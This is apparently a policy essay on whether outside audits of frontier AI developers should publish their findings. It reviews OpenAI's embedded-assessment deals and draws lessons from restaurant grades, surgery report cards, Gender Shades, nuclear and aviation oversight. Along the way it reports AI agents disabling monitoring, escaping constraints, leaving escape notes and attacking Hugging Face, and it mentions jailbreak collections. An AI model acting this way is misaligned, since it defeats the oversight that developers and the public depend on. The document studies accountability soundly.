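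How much an auditor can publish largely depends on how its contract defines "confidential". Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, a common clause in technology companies' contracts with outside firms. If "confidential" covers only source code and the details of training methods, the auditor can still publish most of its conclusions. But the developer effectively has the right to approve the whole report if the term covers anything the auditor learned on the premises. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation were close to this second definition, since OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it did so sparingly.

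Less information is available about the other large developers. Google, Meta and xAI (which signed as SpaceXAI) committed to outside review in the White House Accord, but the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Reuters' account of the negotiations covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. The commitment alone is no reason to assume that the other three companies' auditors could publish findings without permission.

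### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, for using discussions with employees, and for delaying publication under "responsible disclosure". That term normally means giving a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders learn of it. The four organisations have different assignments and, as far as their terms are public, different rights.

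Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. Apollo will publish two reports. The first will cover whether training encourages subversion. The second will cover whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

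OpenAI can restrict Apollo's work at two stages. During the assessment, it may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Before publication, it may request redactions of confidential information. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, describes this as a power to limit the evidence that Apollo can publish. OpenAI may not conceal something at either stage merely because it is unfavourable.

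That last rule protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. Most of the damaging evidence inside an AI company is also confidential, so OpenAI will often have a permitted reason to remove it. But Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". The Illinois law does not give auditors this right.

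Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, it can publish information from those discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms the information (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

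OpenAI has some justification for this rule, because an employee can be mistaken or may know about only part of a system, and a published error could be hard to correct. But employees are most valuable to an auditor when they know something that isn't written down, and such information is the hardest to establish independently. The quoted terms also leave it unclear how much Apollo could say about the subject of a refused attestation. If Apollo could say only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, readers would learn very little.

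OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore have to go to someone other than Apollo.

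Transluce, a non-profit, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training, including tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay that should give the company and the public independent insights. OpenAI will give Transluce access to selected models and to researchers who can explain the tests.

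Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, thezvi reports. This restriction depends on the model's status, not on how sensitive the result is, so it could cover even harmless findings. It also excludes the systems the public otherwise knows least about. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

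METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. The first will cover the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The second would examine OpenAI's monitoring more broadly than the summer pilot did, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope.

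thezvi quotes passages that describe METR's access but not who may redact its findings or how it may use conversations with staff. METR's two summer reviews had different rules on announcing redactions, so neither is a reliable guide to the new agreement.

**Goodfire.** Goodfire's work mainly benefits OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks to thezvi like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The published description lists no grounds for redaction, and Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. Goodfire's publications may be useful research, but readers cannot tell whether they include the unfavourable results.

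### What AEF-1 adds

Auditors can also tell readers about such limits by answering the questions in the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio's disclosure compared its time with OpenAI's Astra model to the standard's benchmark, so readers could see the shortfall without knowing anything about biological testing.

A voluntary standard for evaluators can't make a developer grant more time or accept an unfavourable report. If the developer controls publication by contract, the evaluator may need permission even to disclose a restriction. The standard therefore works best alongside something like Apollo's meta-transparency rights.

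Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier, because most of the information is the evaluator's own. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Readers can consider these disclosures when judging the findings, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

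### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Interviews help auditors only if employees are willing to talk. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. He says the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and he leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

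One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in their access to safety information. Altman had already promised them employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, and "nobody had a good answer".

Balesni's recollection and the stated reason for the dismissals could both be accurate, because he was describing what OpenAI offered the auditors, while the reason concerns what the researchers had shared. An outsider would need to know what information the researchers disclosed, and whether they had permission, to tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing them for being too helpful to auditors.

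Other employees face the same uncertainty, and thezvi thinks the dismissals could discourage them from speaking to outsiders. The November rules might help a little, since employees on the approved list know that the conversation is authorised. They still have to decide how candid to be when their employer controls whether the auditor can publish an unconfirmed statement.

### Whether the terms amount to independence

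The three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism to Boise State Public Radio. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An auditor could use those messages to find problems that nobody had thought to mention in an interview.

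Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the outside team and the staff they meet. OpenAI also sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine contrasts this with METR's position in October that people running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

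thezvi's more basic criticism is that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four went well and every finding were published in full, the public still wouldn't know whether the company keeps its promises. That is one of the main things an audit is supposed to establish, so complete freedom to publish wouldn't make these assessments full audits.

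OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for obtaining official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

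The lack of standards is a fair explanation for starting with short pilots. It explains less well why these terms fall short of "employee-like access", because OpenAI could have adapted the rules its own employees already work under. The better defence is that outsiders pose a risk that employees don't, since they may later work for a rival, and that OpenAI agreed to these assessments when no law required them.

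The Hugging Face report also counts in OpenAI's favour, because OpenAI had broad redaction rights and still let the researchers publish a detailed account of hundreds of its agents attacking another business. But OpenAI had already discussed the incident at the Black Hat security conference, so blocking the report wouldn't have kept the incident secret. A serious fault known only to OpenAI and its auditor would be a harder test of the company's willingness to allow publication.

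## The case for publishing audit findings

People who favour public disclosure don't want outsiders to depend on a developer's goodwill to learn of a serious fault. They include the researchers who signed September's letter on evaluators' independence. Dario Amodei and OpenAI have also endorsed much of the principle, regardless of what their contracts allow. After the October dispute, a corporate adviser and start-up investor made the case more bluntly in a Financial Express opinion piece, asking readers to imagine a drug company that pays for a trial, picks the investigators, chooses which results to publish and then assures patients that the trial was independent.

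### What supporters expect from publication

The moral argument is that people have a right to know about risks that others impose on them. A patient whose hospital uses an AI agent has no contract with the developer, and neither does someone living in a city that an attacker targets with a model's help. The Financial Express writer says companies are asking the public to trust systems "embedded in decisions it may not understand and cannot easily challenge". This right, if it exists, holds even when publication changes nobody's behaviour, just as a patient has a right to know about an illness that doctors can't treat.

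The right covers the existence and seriousness of a risk, not instructions for exploiting it. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* applies a similar limit to AI systems used in areas like hiring and health care. Regulators could require a confidential annex for genuine security or trade-secret concerns, but the public would still get a meaningful summary.

Supporters also expect publication to make AI safer. A bank choosing between two developers' agents has to rely largely on what the developers say about themselves. With published findings, it could pay more for the safer agent or insist on fixes before signing. An insurer covering the bank against the agent's mistakes could charge a lower premium if the bank chose the safer agent. Developers would then earn money from safety work that customers can't currently see.

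Publication would also let other experts check the auditor. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Hiring an auditor partly addresses this problem, but an auditor can also make mistakes, run out of time or go easy on a client. In *Fudging the nudge*, a study of restaurant grading, Ho argues that detailed public inspection data allow independent experts to examine how well an inspection programme works and explain it to consumers.

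Finally, a company can ignore a private warning more easily than a public one. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, told the same workshop that auditors see little accountability from the companies they audit. An auditor can't order a company to fix a problem, but once the finding is public, customers, journalists and legislators can ask whether the company has fixed it.

Some critics think privately arranged evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that evaluators depend on developers for access, and that no law makes a developer hold back a model that an evaluator finds dangerous. The developer can still advertise that outsiders tested the model, and the public may be reassured if the evaluators say nothing about danger. These critics also think developers should have to show that a model is safe, whereas evaluations let them carry on until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

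Publication addresses only part of this criticism. Readers who can see what an evaluator did not test are less likely to be falsely reassured, but the developer can still release the model. Defenders of evaluators reply that a law requiring audits will need competent auditors, and that such a law is easier to pass if they already exist. The Illinois audits will only check whether a company follows its own framework, so the critics' main complaint will still apply to them.

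The claim that publication changes behaviour is easier to test than the claim that people have a right to the findings. The best evidence on behaviour comes from restaurants, heart surgery and an earlier generation of AI products.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to have restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. The case is therefore relevant to the dispute over who should see the results of AI audits.

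Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores with confidential tax records of revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants received letter grades, revenue didn't respond to changes in hygiene scores. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B, and the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control, and found that the grades reduced admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

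This became a standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Ho and his co-authors initially believed the result too. They were designing a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and surrounding King County, and planned to measure hospital admissions. But they found that foodborne admissions fluctuate too much for such a trial to reliably detect even a 20% fall, and wondered why Los Angeles had been different.

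They found an answer by extending the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and adding state records of reported illnesses. In the mid-1990s, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch. Salmonella cases in Los Angeles were already falling before the restaurant grades appeared. In 1998, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

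The original study compared the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and did the same for other digestive illnesses, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect. But its statistical model assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when foodborne admissions were falling and the others were rising. The original model estimates that grading cut foodborne admissions by about 24% when the rest of Southern California is the comparison. When Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ, the estimate became a rise of about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also applied the original model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had just introduced grades, and it produced the same "effect" there.

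Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply with the same title. They still find a decline in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, and the decline is pronounced relative to the centre and north of the state. It is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, which they suggest could be because the Los Angeles grades also improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. Spillovers also wouldn't explain why illness began to fall years before the grades existed, so the outbreak seems the better explanation.

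The grades may still have affected health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the sounder research designs can't detect even substantial effects.

Ho and colleagues didn't challenge the findings on scores and revenue. But the fall in illness was Jin and Leslie's main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without it, higher scores could also reflect more lenient grading. The Transparency Policy Project cites Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, and reports some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has more reason to be lenient than a county inspector has.

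There is better evidence that customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to receive a second one. It probably helped that customers could see the information while choosing where to eat.

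Nobody re-examined the Los Angeles illness result for nearly 15 years, partly because hospital data are hard to obtain. Other experts can check an auditor's conclusion only if they can get the evidence behind it, and AI developers are more reluctant to publish that evidence than any other part of an audit.

### Heart surgery report cards

Surgeons can improve a published score without operating any better by choosing healthier patients. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see that a patient is in worse condition than the records suggest. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because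 of the published death rates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

Early studies nevertheless found large improvements in New York. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) pointed out that those studies had counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turned away the sickest people, the death rate among those they operated on could fall while more heart patients died overall.

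Dranove and colleagues therefore looked at elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little control over who is in this group. The researchers used records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in treatment, costs and health in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

The researchers found that the report cards did some good. Patients ended up in hospitals better suited to them, and NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that teaching hospitals treated a larger share of sicker patients. But surgeons also performed more bypass operations and shifted them towards healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards were harmful, at least in the short run.

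The study didn't measure long-run effects, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that heart care in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trends as elsewhere. Still, it gives serious reason to doubt that an improving public score is enough to show that publication works.

Later research offers evidence for both sides. A 2012 blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality*, concludes from Dranove's study and a newer one that report cards improve quality, and lead surgeons to select patients, only when they are public. Two studies aren't many, but the pattern makes sense because a surgeon whose results stay private has less to gain from improving quality or selecting patients.

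### Face-analysis companies

The evidence closest to modern AI audits comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 study of products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and named the companies when they published the results. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on the group they handled best.

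*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The three companies named in the first study had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the gap in error rates between each product's worst and best groups, in percentage points.

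| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

The comparison's main weakness is that it has no baselines for Amazon and Kairos, so it can't show how much they improved over the same period. It also covers only five companies, which were not chosen at random. But the named companies made large improvements quickly, and two of them mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so publication probably contributed.

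Private disclosure may be partly responsible for the improvement. The researchers sent the three companies their results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press report, and told them when publication would follow. IBM had updated results ready when the researchers presented the study in February, so it was responding, at least at first, to a private warning that came with a publication date. This is good evidence for giving a developer some time before publication, but only weak evidence for keeping findings private permanently.

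The follow-up also shows why outsiders need to check a company's account of its own repairs. IBM claimed an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence.

An improvement on a published test also doesn't prove that related products are fair. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 189 face-recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling such products to police, at least temporarily. The companies acted after nationwide protests, so it's hard to say how much the audits influenced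 them.

Gender Shades also differs from an audit of a frontier developer because the researchers used the products as any paying customer could, so the companies couldn't refuse them access or negotiate what they published. An auditor examining unreleased models needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer that expects embarrassing publicity may offer less of it. The study therefore supports publishing tests of released models more strongly than publishing everything an auditor learns inside the company.

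### How far frontier AI meets the conditions for success

In all three cases, the results depended on readers being able to understand and act on what they read, and on companies being unable to improve their scores without becoming safer. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

An AI audit is much harder to read than a restaurant's letter grade, which a diner can understand at a glance. The AI Assurance Levels would help a little, but they grade the audit, not the developer, and a customer could easily assume that a company audited at AAL-2 is safer than one audited at AAL-1. Large businesses have security staff who can read a full report, and insurers could use one to set premiums. Most other people would depend on journalists and independent experts to interpret the findings, so publication would help them only if somebody did this well.

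Customers have more reason to act on an audit finding when the risk falls on them. A business that learns that one developer's agents tend to delete files can buy from another, if the other product is good enough and switching isn't too expensive. It has much less reason to pay extra because a model might help a stranger build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Diners can protect themselves from a dirty restaurant by eating elsewhere, but boycotting an AI developer doesn't protect anyone from an attack that uses its models. For the catastrophic risks that frontier audits are mainly about, customers will therefore probably put less pressure on developers than they put on restaurants. Most of the pressure would have to come from voters, legislators and courts, which usually act more slowly.

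The third condition looks hardest to meet. A developer can write a lenient framework for its Illinois audits, limit what the auditor sees, or negotiate a shorter visit. If it knows which test the auditor will use, it can also train its model to do well on that test. And if auditors can publish findings only about released models, as in Transluce's current assignment at OpenAI, a company could keep its riskiest model for internal use and still have a good public record.

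Auditors can make this gaming harder. Los Angeles inspectors arrived at random times, and the Gender Shades researchers withheld their photographs from the companies until after the second test. An AI auditor could likewise keep some tests secret and choose when to run them. The auditor could also judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest companies, so that a developer could no longer get a better report by adopting a weaker framework.

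Dranove and colleagues accounted for surgeons' choice of patients by following heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. An equivalent AI audit would cover all of a developer's advanced models, including those that only its staff use, and let the auditor decide which to examine most closely.

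## The case for keeping audit findings confidential

People who favour confidential disclosure think developers will show auditors more if the findings stay within the company or a closed group it has agreed to. They expect auditors to find more problems this way, so they accept that fewer people will learn about each one.

### What confidentiality offers

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how much an evaluator's access to a model can vary. It can range from only sending the model questions and reading its answers to inspecting its internal calculations, retraining it, and reading about its training data and safeguards. An evaluator with more access is less likely to miss a dangerous capability.

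An evaluator also learns things that could do damage outside the audit. It may discover how to get past the model's safeguards, and a leak of that method would help an attacker. It may be able to work out the model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer's reputation may also suffer if the public hears about worrying behaviour.

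Charnock and colleagues still favour more access. They think leaks are unlikely, and that developers can reduce the risk with temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators open, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. With a non-disclosure agreement, a developer can show an auditor more in exchange for confidentiality. A confidential audit lasting months could then do more for safety than a public one lasting days, provided the developer fixed what the auditor found.

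There is little evidence that developers offer this bargain. OpenAI's private report on the Hugging Face attack contained more evidence than the public version, but OpenAI gave the researchers access knowing that they would publish. METR did worry, however, that a harsh report could make developers less likely to invite outsiders again.

Confidentiality could also make interviews more useful. An engineer who doubts that a monitoring system works may tell an auditor if she expects the problem to be fixed quietly, but not if she expects news coverage of her team. But her managers will read even a confidential report, and she may fear their reaction more than the public's. She mainly needs the auditor to conceal who said what, which it can also do in a published report.

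The security argument is stronger, because publishing a weakness before the developer repairs it can help attackers more than users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone defeat them. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends confidentiality agreements and giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". A developer that followed this advice would get confidentiality from auditors without giving them deeper access in return.

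The Forum takes no explicit position on publishing findings, but it distinguishes three reasons for hiring an outsider. The outsider may check the developer's own tests, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Confidentiality is easiest to defend when an outsider, such as a biologist, helps design an internal test, because the outsider is working as a consultant. When the developer cites an outsider's work to persuade the public that a model is safe, the public has a much stronger claim to know what the outsider concluded.

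### How developers share information with one another

Companies can share information in a closed group that includes their competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them as weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company may use what it receives only for nine listed purposes, such as improving its safeguards or testing its own systems. The restriction is meant to let a company warn its competitors without helping them build better products.

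The Forum argues that such exchanges lose their value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It therefore does not want participation to trigger a duty to report to the authorities. It accepts that governments may require reports of serious incidents, but thinks companies should usually discuss near misses and early warnings through voluntary channels.

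*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Forum said the information had supported members' efforts to make their systems safer, and that it planned to invite other frontier developers to take part. This is encouraging, but the Forum is describing its own programme and gives no figures. The full agreement isn't public either, so, as a comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

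The arrangement also covers only part of what an auditor might find. It clearly covers a new jailbreak, which rivals could then learn about. But a finding that a developer released a model in breach of its own safety policy doesn't seem to fit any of the three categories, so rivals wouldn't learn about it through the arrangement.

### The fear of lawsuits

An audit finding is a dated record of what a company knew. Suppose an auditor warns in May that agents could escape from a test environment, and they do so in July. Anyone who sues can use the report to argue that the company foresaw the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to limit the audit or not commission one.

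California's suit against OpenAI is a useful test of this worry. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

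Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger, so an earlier warning from an auditor would have helped his case. But he seems to have built the case mainly from other material. He relies on OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. He also quotes OpenAI's public assurances about safety and cites later incidents that the company or third parties identified.

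*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press account in Broadband Breakfast, also describes two OpenAI publications. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

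Bonta names no outside assessment in his introduction to the complaint, but some of the material may have come from one. Press accounts of the suit put the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the figure METR and Redwood published in August. OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring concerned the same subject as METR and Redwood's pilot review, although Bonta attributes the information to OpenAI. Even if both facts came from the outside researchers, they added detail to a case the state could have brought without them, because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself.

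Other legal actions over these incidents follow a similar pattern. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent by state attorneys general three weeks before the outside report appeared, quoted press accounts of earlier warning signs, including notes an agent had left on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that suit, opens with a series of incidents and cites news reports for them.

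Publishing outside reports can also help a defendant. When OpenAI responded to California's suit, its spokesperson listed publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the attack. A company that kept all its audits secret would find it harder to make that point.

The litigation worry is more convincing as a concern about future cases. Investigators now know that outsiders examine these companies, and a confidentiality clause doesn't normally defeat a subpoena. Alabama's attorney general has demanded all potentially relevant documents, data and information from OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A demand that broad could cover an unpublished audit report.

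*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who helped re-examine the Los Angeles restaurant grades, as saying that discovery in the case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Each side must hand over evidence during discovery, so a developer that wanted to keep its audits out of court would need a legal privilege as well as an auditor who keeps the findings confidential.

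### When US states made environmental audits privileged

In 1993, Oregon created a legal privilege for companies' audits of their own compliance with environmental law, and more than 20 states had passed audit laws of some kind by the end of the decade. Some made audit reports privileged, so opponents generally couldn't obtain them or use them in court. Others gave immunity from some penalties to companies that reported and corrected violations. Many did both. Supporters argued that companies would look harder for violations if the results couldn't hurt them.

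The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege. Its own 1995 policy offered lower penalties to companies that found violations, disclosed them promptly and fixed them. A privilege by itself rewards companies for looking for violations but not for reporting them to the regulator.

Research supports lower penalties more than it supports secrecy. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies audited more in states with audit laws. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the federal policy if they had immunity for what they disclosed, but also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. The companies were responding partly to pressure from regulators, which a privilege that keeps audits confidential doesn't create.

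Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy were typically minor, and many were record-keeping or reporting failures. The companies may have had few serious violations, or they may have chosen not to disclose them. An AI developer with a similar choice could report a missing document but not a failed safeguard.

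### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation has gone further in protecting people who report mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes details that could identify the people involved before anyone else sees them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

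NASA puts many anonymised pilots' accounts in a public database, so other pilots can learn about a confusing runway sign without learning who misread it. This is a good model for interviews with AI staff. But it does little to justify keeping audit findings confidential, because the public can read what happened.

Airlines can report their own violations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and avoid a fine if they correct them. Federal law lets the agency withhold safety information that companies submit voluntarily. Some early warnings therefore stay private, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions.

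### Nuclear plants and their confidential ratings

US nuclear power is the best example of private findings that put pressure on companies. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which the public doesn't see.

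Chief executives of nuclear companies see each other's ratings at a private annual meeting, where the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) goes through the results. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face people who understand what the rating means. Joseph Rees describes this peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the fear that one more serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against the entire industry.

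The executives also have money at stake. If an accident's costs exceed the responsible plant's liability insurance, federal law makes all reactor operators contribute. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A bad rating can therefore raise a plant's premiums even though customers never hear of it.

A typical reactor went from around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

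The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the strength and the weakness of private pressure, which became much more effective there once the regulator had acted publicly. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and senior executives soon left.

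### Objections and replies

Confidentiality can hide a company's failure to fix the problems an audit finds. AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. These were incidents rather than audit findings, but a company that is slow to disclose an incident may also be slow to repair a flaw that only it and its auditor know about.

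Telling a regulator doesn't necessarily solve this problem if the regulator also keeps the secret. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying planes it hadn't yet inspected. The public learned of this a year later, after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress.

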